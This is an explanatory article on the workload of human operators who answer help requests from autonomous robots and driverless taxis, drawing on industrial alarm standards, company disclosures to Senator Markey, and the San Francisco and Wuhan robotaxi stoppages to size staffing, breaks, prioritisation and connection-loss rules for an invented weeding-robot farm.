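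According to Chemical Engineering, the limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that took part in the committees, so they are less scientific than they look. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operator consoles and found that only about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, while about another quarter averaged between one and two. The overall average was 2.3 per ten minutes, almost the same as the invented fleet's rate, and the sample probably included too many of the better-performing consoles. Many people evidently work at such a rate, but the records do not show how many mistakes they make.

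Chemical Processing calls the limits conservative, based on the Louisiana experiments. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that effective alarms depend on the right choices, not on a specific number. Both points are fair, but a plant manager still needs some threshold for taking a closer look.

An average can also hide dangerous periods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, well within the limit, but included one burst of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can deal with at most ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of the alarms in those two bursts probably went unattended.

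A farm should therefore count requests over short periods as well as whole days. If the invented fleet's requests arrive at random, five or more will come in roughly one ten-minute period in ten, or about six times a day. Five requests at two minutes each fill the whole period.

### Why a robot's request is not quite an alarm

An alarm in a chemical plant means there is a problem the operator must act on. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the limit is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs about that long, on average, to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. A weeding robot's request takes two minutes, so an operator could handle more requests than alarms if time were the only constraint.

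Estimates of the time an operator needs per alarm vary widely. Reising and Montgomery cite an analysis of videos of operators handling simulated plant emergencies, which found an average of about 49 seconds. Combined with older advice to keep people busy for no more than 80% of the available time, that gives about one minute per alarm. A farm cannot simply convert the alarm limit into a request limit when the time assumed for each alarm could be one minute or ten.

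Robot operators have two other advantages over plant operators. Each alarm interrupts a plant operator's other duties, whereas answering requests is the robot operator's main job. A plant can also get closer to a dangerous state while an alarm goes unanswered, but a weeding robot that has stopped safely usually does no harm beyond delaying the day's work.

Many alarms in an industrial plant have an obvious response. In one of Hollifield's examples, a pump has stopped, so the operator restarts it or starts the spare. But each request from a weeding robot shows a new scene, and a wrong "drive on" can cause damage within seconds. Most of these requests are also false alarms, whereas an industrial plant is supposed to remove any alarm that does not need action.

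The IChemE Safety Centre advises industries without large central control rooms to adapt the limits to their own work. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 includes new material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). That material may suit farms better. ISA last updated its standard in 2016 and has since started another revision. Until someone measures robot operators' mistakes at different request rates, a farm could treat 12 requests an hour as a reason to start checking operators' answers more carefully.

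### More reports against more mistakes

More sensitive triggers reveal hazards that the robots would otherwise have driven past, but they also produce more reports, which may make the operator miss more of the hazards already on the screen.

Suppose the invented fleet reports seven real hazards a day and the operator misses 2% of them, or 0.14 a day. The farm then makes the triggers more sensitive, so each robot asks for help after 15 minutes of work instead of 30. By the waiting model, the eight robots would send about 238 requests a day instead of 144, and the operator would be busy 79% of the time. If this raised the miss rate to 6%, the operator would miss 0.42 of the original seven hazards a day, or one every two or three working days instead of one a week. Both miss rates are assumptions.

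Let *x* be the number of additional hazards that the new triggers reveal each day. With the old triggers, the robots drove past all of these and the operator missed 0.14 others. With the new ones, the operator misses 6% of the total. The two settings are equally safe when

*x* + 0.14 = 0.06 × (7 + *x*)

This gives *x* = 0.28 / 0.94, or about 0.3, so the new triggers have to reveal more than three additional hazards every ten days to make the farm safer. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally serious and leaves out the drop in the area the robots cover when they stop more often.

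Whether there are that many hazards left to find depends on how well the robots already detect them. If they detect 99% of hazards, seven reports a day imply only about 0.07 undetected hazards, so even perfect triggers could not make up for the operator's additional mistakes. If the robots detect 90%, they drive past about 0.78 hazards a day. New triggers that revealed half of these would reduce the daily total of missed hazards from 0.92 to 0.83. Under these assumptions, greater sensitivity cannot reduce that total if the robots already detect more than about 96% of hazards.

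The result depends considerably on how well the operator copes. If the miss rate is 3% instead of the assumed 6%, the new triggers need to reveal only 0.07 additional hazards a day. A second operator might keep the rate near 2%, though the rarity of hazards would still affect both people. If the robots detect 90% of hazards, the farm would avoid about 0.38 more incidents a day with a second operator than with the old triggers. At $2,000 each, those incidents would cost about $760, compared with $300 for the second operator's wages.

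A farm therefore needs to know its robots' detection rate and its operators' miss rate before it changes the triggers. A near miss with a dog is a good reason to look for the fault that caused it, but making all the triggers more sensitive could leave the farm less safe.

### What companies disclose about real workloads

Driverless vehicle companies don't publish how many requests their staff handle. Markey (2026) asked seven companies how often remote assistance sessions occurred, for example per mile or per trip, and what share led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

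The companies avoid the question in different ways. Interiano, writing for Aurora, says only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argues that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Tesla skips the question in its numbered answers and cites trade secrets later in the letter. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen, but treats the figures as confidential and considers the raw number irrelevant to how well its software drives.

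Waymo has a point that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, since its cars request advice even when they could continue alone. But the number is highly relevant to how tired its agents are. The company records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could probably calculate the average load on an agent easily.

Waymo's published totals give more than 800 rides a day for each agent post, or about 34 an hour. An agent would respond between three and four times an hour if one ride in ten needed an answer, and 34 times if every ride did.

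The agents' time limits how many requests they can answer. Waymo says the average request gets a reply within seconds. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 an hour, or about three and a half per ride. The true load could be anywhere below that. Ordinary agents have a higher load than these averages suggest, because the totals include the event response team.

The one account from an individual worker comes from a 2021 Reuters report, cited in Markey's letter, in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is fewer than four times an hour. Waymo publicly reported only 21 disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey calls the difference unexplained, but the two figures may count different events. The account is also too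 old to describe Waymo's present service.

Even a full answer to Markey's question would not have shown the operators' workload, because a rate per mile has to be combined with the number of people on duty. Companies would also need to separate the requests that an agent opened from those that the car resolved before anyone opened them. If the car drives on while an agent is studying a picture, the agent has been interrupted even without giving an answer. The most useful figures would be the number of requests opened per agent-hour, on average and in the busiest hour, and the share of wrong answers.

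### Shifts and breaks

The companies were more open about working hours. Four of them gave details in their replies to Markey:

| Company | Hours | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and additional breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, and 30 minutes for lunch |
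| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, and 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, such as 9 pm to 6 am | Agents can log out when tired |

Aurora's schedule averages 42 hours a week, which is not unusual, but the last hours of a 12-hour night shift are a concern. If requests are rare, the operator has to stay alert with little to do. Aurora trains its staff about fatigue, gives them time off for it, and forbids retaliation against those who report it. The letter does not give error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether these measures are enough.

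Waymo's system removes an agent from the pool as soon as they log out, and other agents receive the work. This makes it easy to take a break, but tired people may not notice that their judgement is getting worse. A fixed break, such as May Mobility's, does not require them to notice. Tesla allows operators to stop if they report fatigue, but someone who works while drowsy may lose their job. This threat could lead some people to report tiredness early and others to hide it.

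May Mobility's rule would give the invented farm's operator six short breaks and lunch in a 10-hour day, totaling 90 minutes. About 22 requests would normally arrive during those breaks. If nobody covered a ten-minute break, about three of the eight robots would be standing still by the end of it. The farm would lose a little weeding, but that is safer than having a tired person answer quickly, as long as the robots can wait where they are. The farm would still need someone to cover lunch and to respond to an emergency call during any break.

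### Fewer and clearer reports

Removing repeated reports is usually the easiest remedy for too many reports. Hollifield finds that 60% to 80% of all alarms in chemical plants commonly come from just 10 to 30 sources. Across 15 improvement projects at power plants, 52% of alarms came from sources that rapidly switched on and off. An engineer can find the sources that produce the most alarms by sorting the alarm log by frequency.

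A gap between the limit that pauses a robot and the limit that lets it resume often prevents repeated reports. Suppose a weeding robot pauses when the wind exceeds 10 metres a second and resumes as soon as it drops below 10. On a gusty day, it could send dozens of reports. If it waits until the wind drops below 8, it will send far fewer. A short delay before a report also helps, because a bird in the robot's path may leave before anyone has to look at it. The delay must apply only to the report, and the robot must still stop immediately.

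If half of the invented fleet's requests were repeats, removing them would reduce the total from 144 a day to about 77. The seven real hazards would then make up 9% of requests instead of 5%. Operators would be less hurried, and the change would also help with their distrust of requests and the rarity of real hazards.

Evidence from medical alerts supports this remedy. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting an automatic computer reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so visits with more reminders may have differed in other ways.

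Grouping reports by priority helps mainly when there are very many of them. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, the Louisiana students responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. Professionals gained less, which may be because they had far fewer high-priority alarms than the students, but 80% of them preferred the grouped screen.

A farm could group requests by the robot's location and answer those from robots on farm tracks first. This is safer than relying on the robot's classification of the object in front of it, which may be wrong.

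Better screens can save operators time without removing any reports. When Porat and colleagues displayed all the drones' readings together and marked the abnormal ones, the time to check one drone fell from five minutes to two. Operators noticed most faults early, after five seconds on average. The same design worked about equally well with ten drones, although only five people took part.

### Test cases and second opinions

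One way to deal with the rarity of hazards is to plant test cases. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners find something more often and managers can measure their performance. In laboratory tests published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

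If the invented farm added seven recorded hazards a day to the queue as tests, the share of requests with a hazard would rise from about 5% to 9%. The tests would take 14 minutes of the operator's time a day. The farm could also use the results to measure its miss rate instead of assuming 2% or 6%, but one day's results would be too few for a reliable estimate. In 20 working days, an operator would see 140 test cases and miss about three at the lower rate or eight at the higher one.

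The software must prevent an answer to a test from reaching a real robot. It should also tell the operator that a request was a test as soon as they have answered, so that nobody goes into the field to rescue a fawn that was only in a recording. If tests look different from real requests, operators will learn to recognise them, and the results will overstate how well they handle real ones.

The companies mostly check operators' answers afterwards. Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests and temporarily withdraws an operator who shows a gap in knowledge. Waymo samples events for monthly coaching. Such audits can find mistakes in real work, which planted tests cannot, but a random sample will contain few hazards if hazards are rare.

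A second review can catch a mistake before the robot moves, but the second person should not see the first person's answer. An operator who misses 6% of hazards would overlook, on average, 0.42 of the seven daily hazards. If a second person had the same miss rate and judged independently, only about 0.03 hazards a day would get past both. If half of the first person's misses came from pictures too poor for anyone to interpret, about 0.22 a day would get past both.

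Having a second person review every "drive on" would nearly double the work, because almost all of the 144 requests involve harmless objects. The farm could limit second reviews to cases where the robot would drive over an object it cannot identify. Twenty of these a day would take 40 minutes of the second person's time. Making the robot go round such objects would remove the need for these reviews.

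When requests rise despite these measures, a farm can run fewer robots. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. A farm with one operator has fewer options, but it could pause the two of its eight robots that have sent the most requests whenever the total for the past hour exceeds 12.

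## What happens when many robots need help at once, or the connection fails?

Pausing two robots helps when requests build up over an hour, but a dust cloud can stop all eight robots in the invented weeding fleet within a minute. The operator takes 2 minutes to help each one, so the first robot gets help immediately, the second waits 2 minutes and the eighth waits 14. The average wait is 7 minutes, compared with 1.3 on an ordinary day.

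The ordinary waiting model assumes that robots stop independently, so it predicts that all eight would be stopped at the same time about once in 400 working days. Dust could stop them all several times in a dry week, and a power cut at the farm's radio mast or a faulty software update could also stop them all. One operator may therefore manage eight robots well for months but have far too many to handle on an afternoon when they all stop together.

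A persistent problem disrupts work more than a single burst of requests. If each robot in the dust works for only 5 minutes before it stops again, the operator can keep at most two or three robots working, and each request waits about 9 minutes.

### Sharing operators between farms

Two farms with eight robots and one operator each could let either operator answer any request. This helps a great deal if dust stops the robots on one farm while the other is quiet, but not at all if the same cause stops both fleets:

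| Robots stopped | Operators answering | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on one farm | 1 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8 on one farm | 2, shared | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 16 on both farms | 2, shared | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |

Adding more farms does not change the last row. If ten farms shared ten operators and a bad update stopped all 80 robots, the average wait would still be 7 minutes. Installing each update on a single robot a day before the others is better protection against bad updates.

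Some problems that affect many robots at once are outside anyone's control. On 10 and 11 May 2024, a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning on tractors in the American Midwest during corn planting, 404 Media reported. Some farmers stopped work, and a chain of John Deere dealerships warned that rows planted during the storm might not be where the tractors' maps placed them. Those tractors had drivers, but a robot using the mapped plant positions to weed weeks later could have cut down the crop without sending a request for help.

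### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented surge of requests for help comes from driverless taxis. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, puts the start of the outage at about 1:09 pm.

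Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask remote staff to confirm its decision, a precaution from the early days of the service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that Saturday. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

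According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they were stopped for two minutes or more. That many cars would be half of Waymo's fleet across six cities, so the figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two more.

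Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo suspended the service a little after 7 pm, about six hours after the power failed if ThaiCERT's time is right. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. They returned to the roads on Sunday afternoon. Waymo links the pause to the city's advice to stay off the streets, but Mayor Daniel Lurie says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he phoned the chief executive and asked the company to get its cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles.

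A single burst of questions would not have caused hours of trouble. If 1,500 cars had each asked one question at once, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the 70 agents Waymo has on duty worldwide could have cleared the queue in about 11 minutes. But a car that got its answer could soon reach another dead light and ask again. Some agents were presumably also busy with other cities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software contained the rule that made the cars request confirmation. Confirming normally takes an agent a few seconds, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, they are all held up in traffic. A rule that was sensible for a small fleet can therefore become harmful as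 the fleet grows.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dead traffic lights with less hesitation. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it described more training for hotline staff, better staffing for major incidents and a triage system for urgent problems. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic and could not say how many staff it had added, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would cope with another power cut. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires driverless-car companies to let emergency services reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

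### The stoppage in Wuhan

Requests reached Waymo's staff in San Francisco but had to wait, while in the Chinese city of Wuhan the connection itself may have failed. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some taxis stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

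A traffic police officer said 100 or more Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so roughly one in ten stopped.

Police reported no injuries. The car doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. One passenger said the system kept cutting off his emergency-button calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site.

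The police blamed a "system failure". By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

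A commentary published on iFeng in July 2026 is more definite, though it names no source. It claims that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers. If it is right, extra operators could not have helped, because their answers would not have reached the cars. The safe stop would also have made things worse. Drivers can steer around the hazard of one car stopped in a fast lane, but 100 stopped cars can block a city's main roads and the emergency vehicles that use them.

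The consequences lasted much longer than in San Francisco. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and the authorities stopped issuing new driverless taxi licences throughout China that month. They finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and have gradually resumed licensing. iFeng Tech reported on 3 August that customers could order the taxis again in three Wuhan districts, after about four months.

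China's new mandatory safety standard regulates when and how an automated vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The iFeng commentary says the draft sent for approval also required vehicles to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help on their own. Xinhua's summary of the published standard does not mention that rule. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles, so it would not apply to a weeding robot, but requiring farm robots to handle these failures on their own would also make sense.

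### Whom to help first

When several robots are waiting, the operator or the software has to choose which to help first. If every request takes equally long, the order affects which robots wait longest but not the average wait.

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple, but it ignores where the robots are. Suppose the seventh of the eight robots in the dust is blocking a farm track that a lorry needs in 7 minutes. In arrival order, the operator reaches that robot after 12 minutes and clears the track after 14, so the lorry waits for 7. If the operator helps that robot first, the track is clear after 2 minutes and the lorry doesn't wait. The robots' total waiting time stays the same, because that robot waits 12 minutes less and six others each wait 2 minutes more.

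Operators can help the robot in the most dangerous place first only if someone knows which one it is. In San Francisco, the cars blocking ambulances should have been helped first. The city's dispatchers could have identified them but were on hold, because the surge had also delayed the hotline. A farm should therefore keep its emergency phone number separate from the robots' queue and let a call interrupt whatever the operator is doing.

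Ranking robots by the time left before harm works well until the operator can't help them all in time. Suppose four robots will cause damage after 1, 2, 4 and 6 minutes, and each needs 2 minutes of help. An operator who takes them in that order finishes after 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, too late for all four. Skipping the first robot, which can't be helped in time anyway, lets the operator help the other three before they cause damage. A farm could have operators handle danger to people first, then the robot with the nearest deadline they can still meet, then everything else in order of arrival.

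Software can also learn which robot to put first. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Gokul Swamy, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues recorded which robot a person chose to help when there were only a few. They used these choices to estimate what made a robot seem urgent to that person. With a larger fleet, the software selected the robot it predicted the person would choose if they could look at all of them. In a study with twelve participants, this helped people guide simulated robots to their destinations.

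Fleet-DAgger (2022) instead ranks robots by a score based on signals such as the software's uncertainty and the predicted risk. Hoque and colleagues tested it in the simulations described earlier and on four real robot arms with two remote helpers. They concluded that how people are allocated to robots significantly affects the fleet's performance.

On a farm, the person may have to walk to each robot that needs help. In *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022), Tianchen Ji, Roy Dong and Katherine Driggs-Campbell present a method that plans a route between these robots, weighing the travel against the benefit of restarting each one. On a simulated farm, the method completed the work sooner than simpler rules did and used less of the person's time.

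Learned scores will probably help least when many robots stop at once. Eight robots in the same dust would have similar camera images and similar uncertainty, so their scores would be almost equal. Software trained on ordinary days would also have few examples of such an event. The robots' locations and deadlines would then be a better guide to which robot to help first.

If all the robots have the same problem, the operator may be able to answer them together. A single instruction, such as "Wait until the sensors are clear, then check the path and continue", could save most of the 16 minutes that eight separate answers would need. A group order to drive on regardless would be dangerous, because one wrong answer would affect eight robots. Waymo's update for power cuts is a kind of group answer, since it gives every car information it would otherwise have requested.

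### Slow connections

Even when an operator is free, pictures and answers take time to travel. The report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists the one-way delays that companies disclosed:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | Not listed |
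| Waymo, American centres | 150 | Not listed |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These figures leave out the time a person needs to read the request and decide. The companies also took these measurements themselves, and an average is of limited use for predicting the delay when a robot is in a valley with poor reception.

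Delay matters most in remote driving, because the driver is constantly correcting the vehicle's movement. By Motional's figures, a correction would reach the vehicle 380 milliseconds plus the driver's reaction time after the event that prompted it. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels about 5 metres in 380 milliseconds. The driver also sees the effect of each correction late, so they may keep turning the wheel after the car has turned enough, then have to steer back. Motional does not allow remote driving, and the delay is a good reason for that policy.

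Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Lower speeds reduce the risk but do not remove it. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. A weeding robot moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres, which could be enough for its blade to cut a lettuce.

With remote assistance, the robot keeps control of its own movement, so an extra quarter of a second makes little difference when an answer already takes several seconds. Waymo gave this reason in its reply to Markey for saying that remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. The company has a commercial interest in the argument because half of its agents are overseas, but the reasoning is sound as long as the car checks the scene again before it moves.

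Markey's report argues that a delayed image could still lead to outdated advice, and that nobody has established what delay is safe for remote assistance. A practical safeguard is to give every command an expiry time. May Mobility's system, for example, blocks expired commands. If a weeding robot's operator sends "drive on" just before the radio fails, the robot should not carry out the command when the signal returns ten minutes later.

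### When contact is lost

Most of the companies told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without any contact. According to their replies, they differ in the details:

- Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop.
- Nuro's vehicles automatically come to a safe state if the connection fails completely.
- Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.
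- Zoox's taxis can drive without contact and can pull over by themselves.

Tesla's letter describes checks on the connection before remote driving begins but does not explain what happens if it fails during a manoeuvre.

The letters describe designs and give no test results. Markey's report points out that the designs depend on a car always being able to get off the road without guidance. A car that has just asked for help because its lane is blocked may not be able to, and it is also the car most likely to be using the connection when the connection fails.

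Backup centres protect against the loss of a whole centre. Waymo has four and automatically transfers work if one goes down. Zoox also has several, so it can keep working through routine events such as fire drills. But a spare centre doesn't help if the phone network around the vehicles fails, so a farm might also need a second radio link and someone close enough to reach the robots in person.

A farm also has to decide how long a robot may work without a signal. Suppose each of the eight weeding robots loses contact ten times an hour, for 3 seconds each time. If the robots stop after 1 second without a signal, the fleet makes 80 unnecessary stops an hour. If they stop after 5 seconds, they make none, but a robot can travel 2.5 metres while no one can stop it remotely. The longer limit is reasonable only if the robot's own sensors can detect a person and stop it. In the European Union, a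 machine may not operate without an active supervisory function, so farms there have little freedom to set a longer limit.

When the signal returns after a long break, all eight robots may send their reports at once. The farm could prevent this second surge by letting robots resume automatically if they stopped only because they lost the signal and their path is clear. The others could send their most urgent report first.

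### Taking robots out of service

Zoox makes fewer taxis available when its remote staff are too busy, which can keep a surge from growing. In its reply to Markey, Zoox does not specify how busy staff must be before it does this or how often it has done so.

Withdrawing some robots shortens the wait for urgent requests far more than it reduces the work done. In the dust, where each robot stops after 5 minutes, one operator with eight robots keeps about 2.5 of them working, and requests wait an average of 9 minutes. If the farm parks five robots, the remaining three do the work of about 1.8 robots, so the farm loses less than one robot's work, and the average wait falls to 1.4 minutes.

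The farm has to act early, because a robot that has already stopped may need the operator's help to leave. Waymo suspended service after its cars had been blocking streets, and driving back to the depots could have taken them past more traffic lights that were out. Waymo parked the cars first and brought them back in waves, which limited how many could need help at once.

On the invented farm, when three robots are waiting for help, any robot still working could finish its row, park clear of the tracks and stay there until the queue is empty. The operator should be able to override this rule, either to keep robots working or to park them sooner, and to park the whole fleet before a forecast dust storm.
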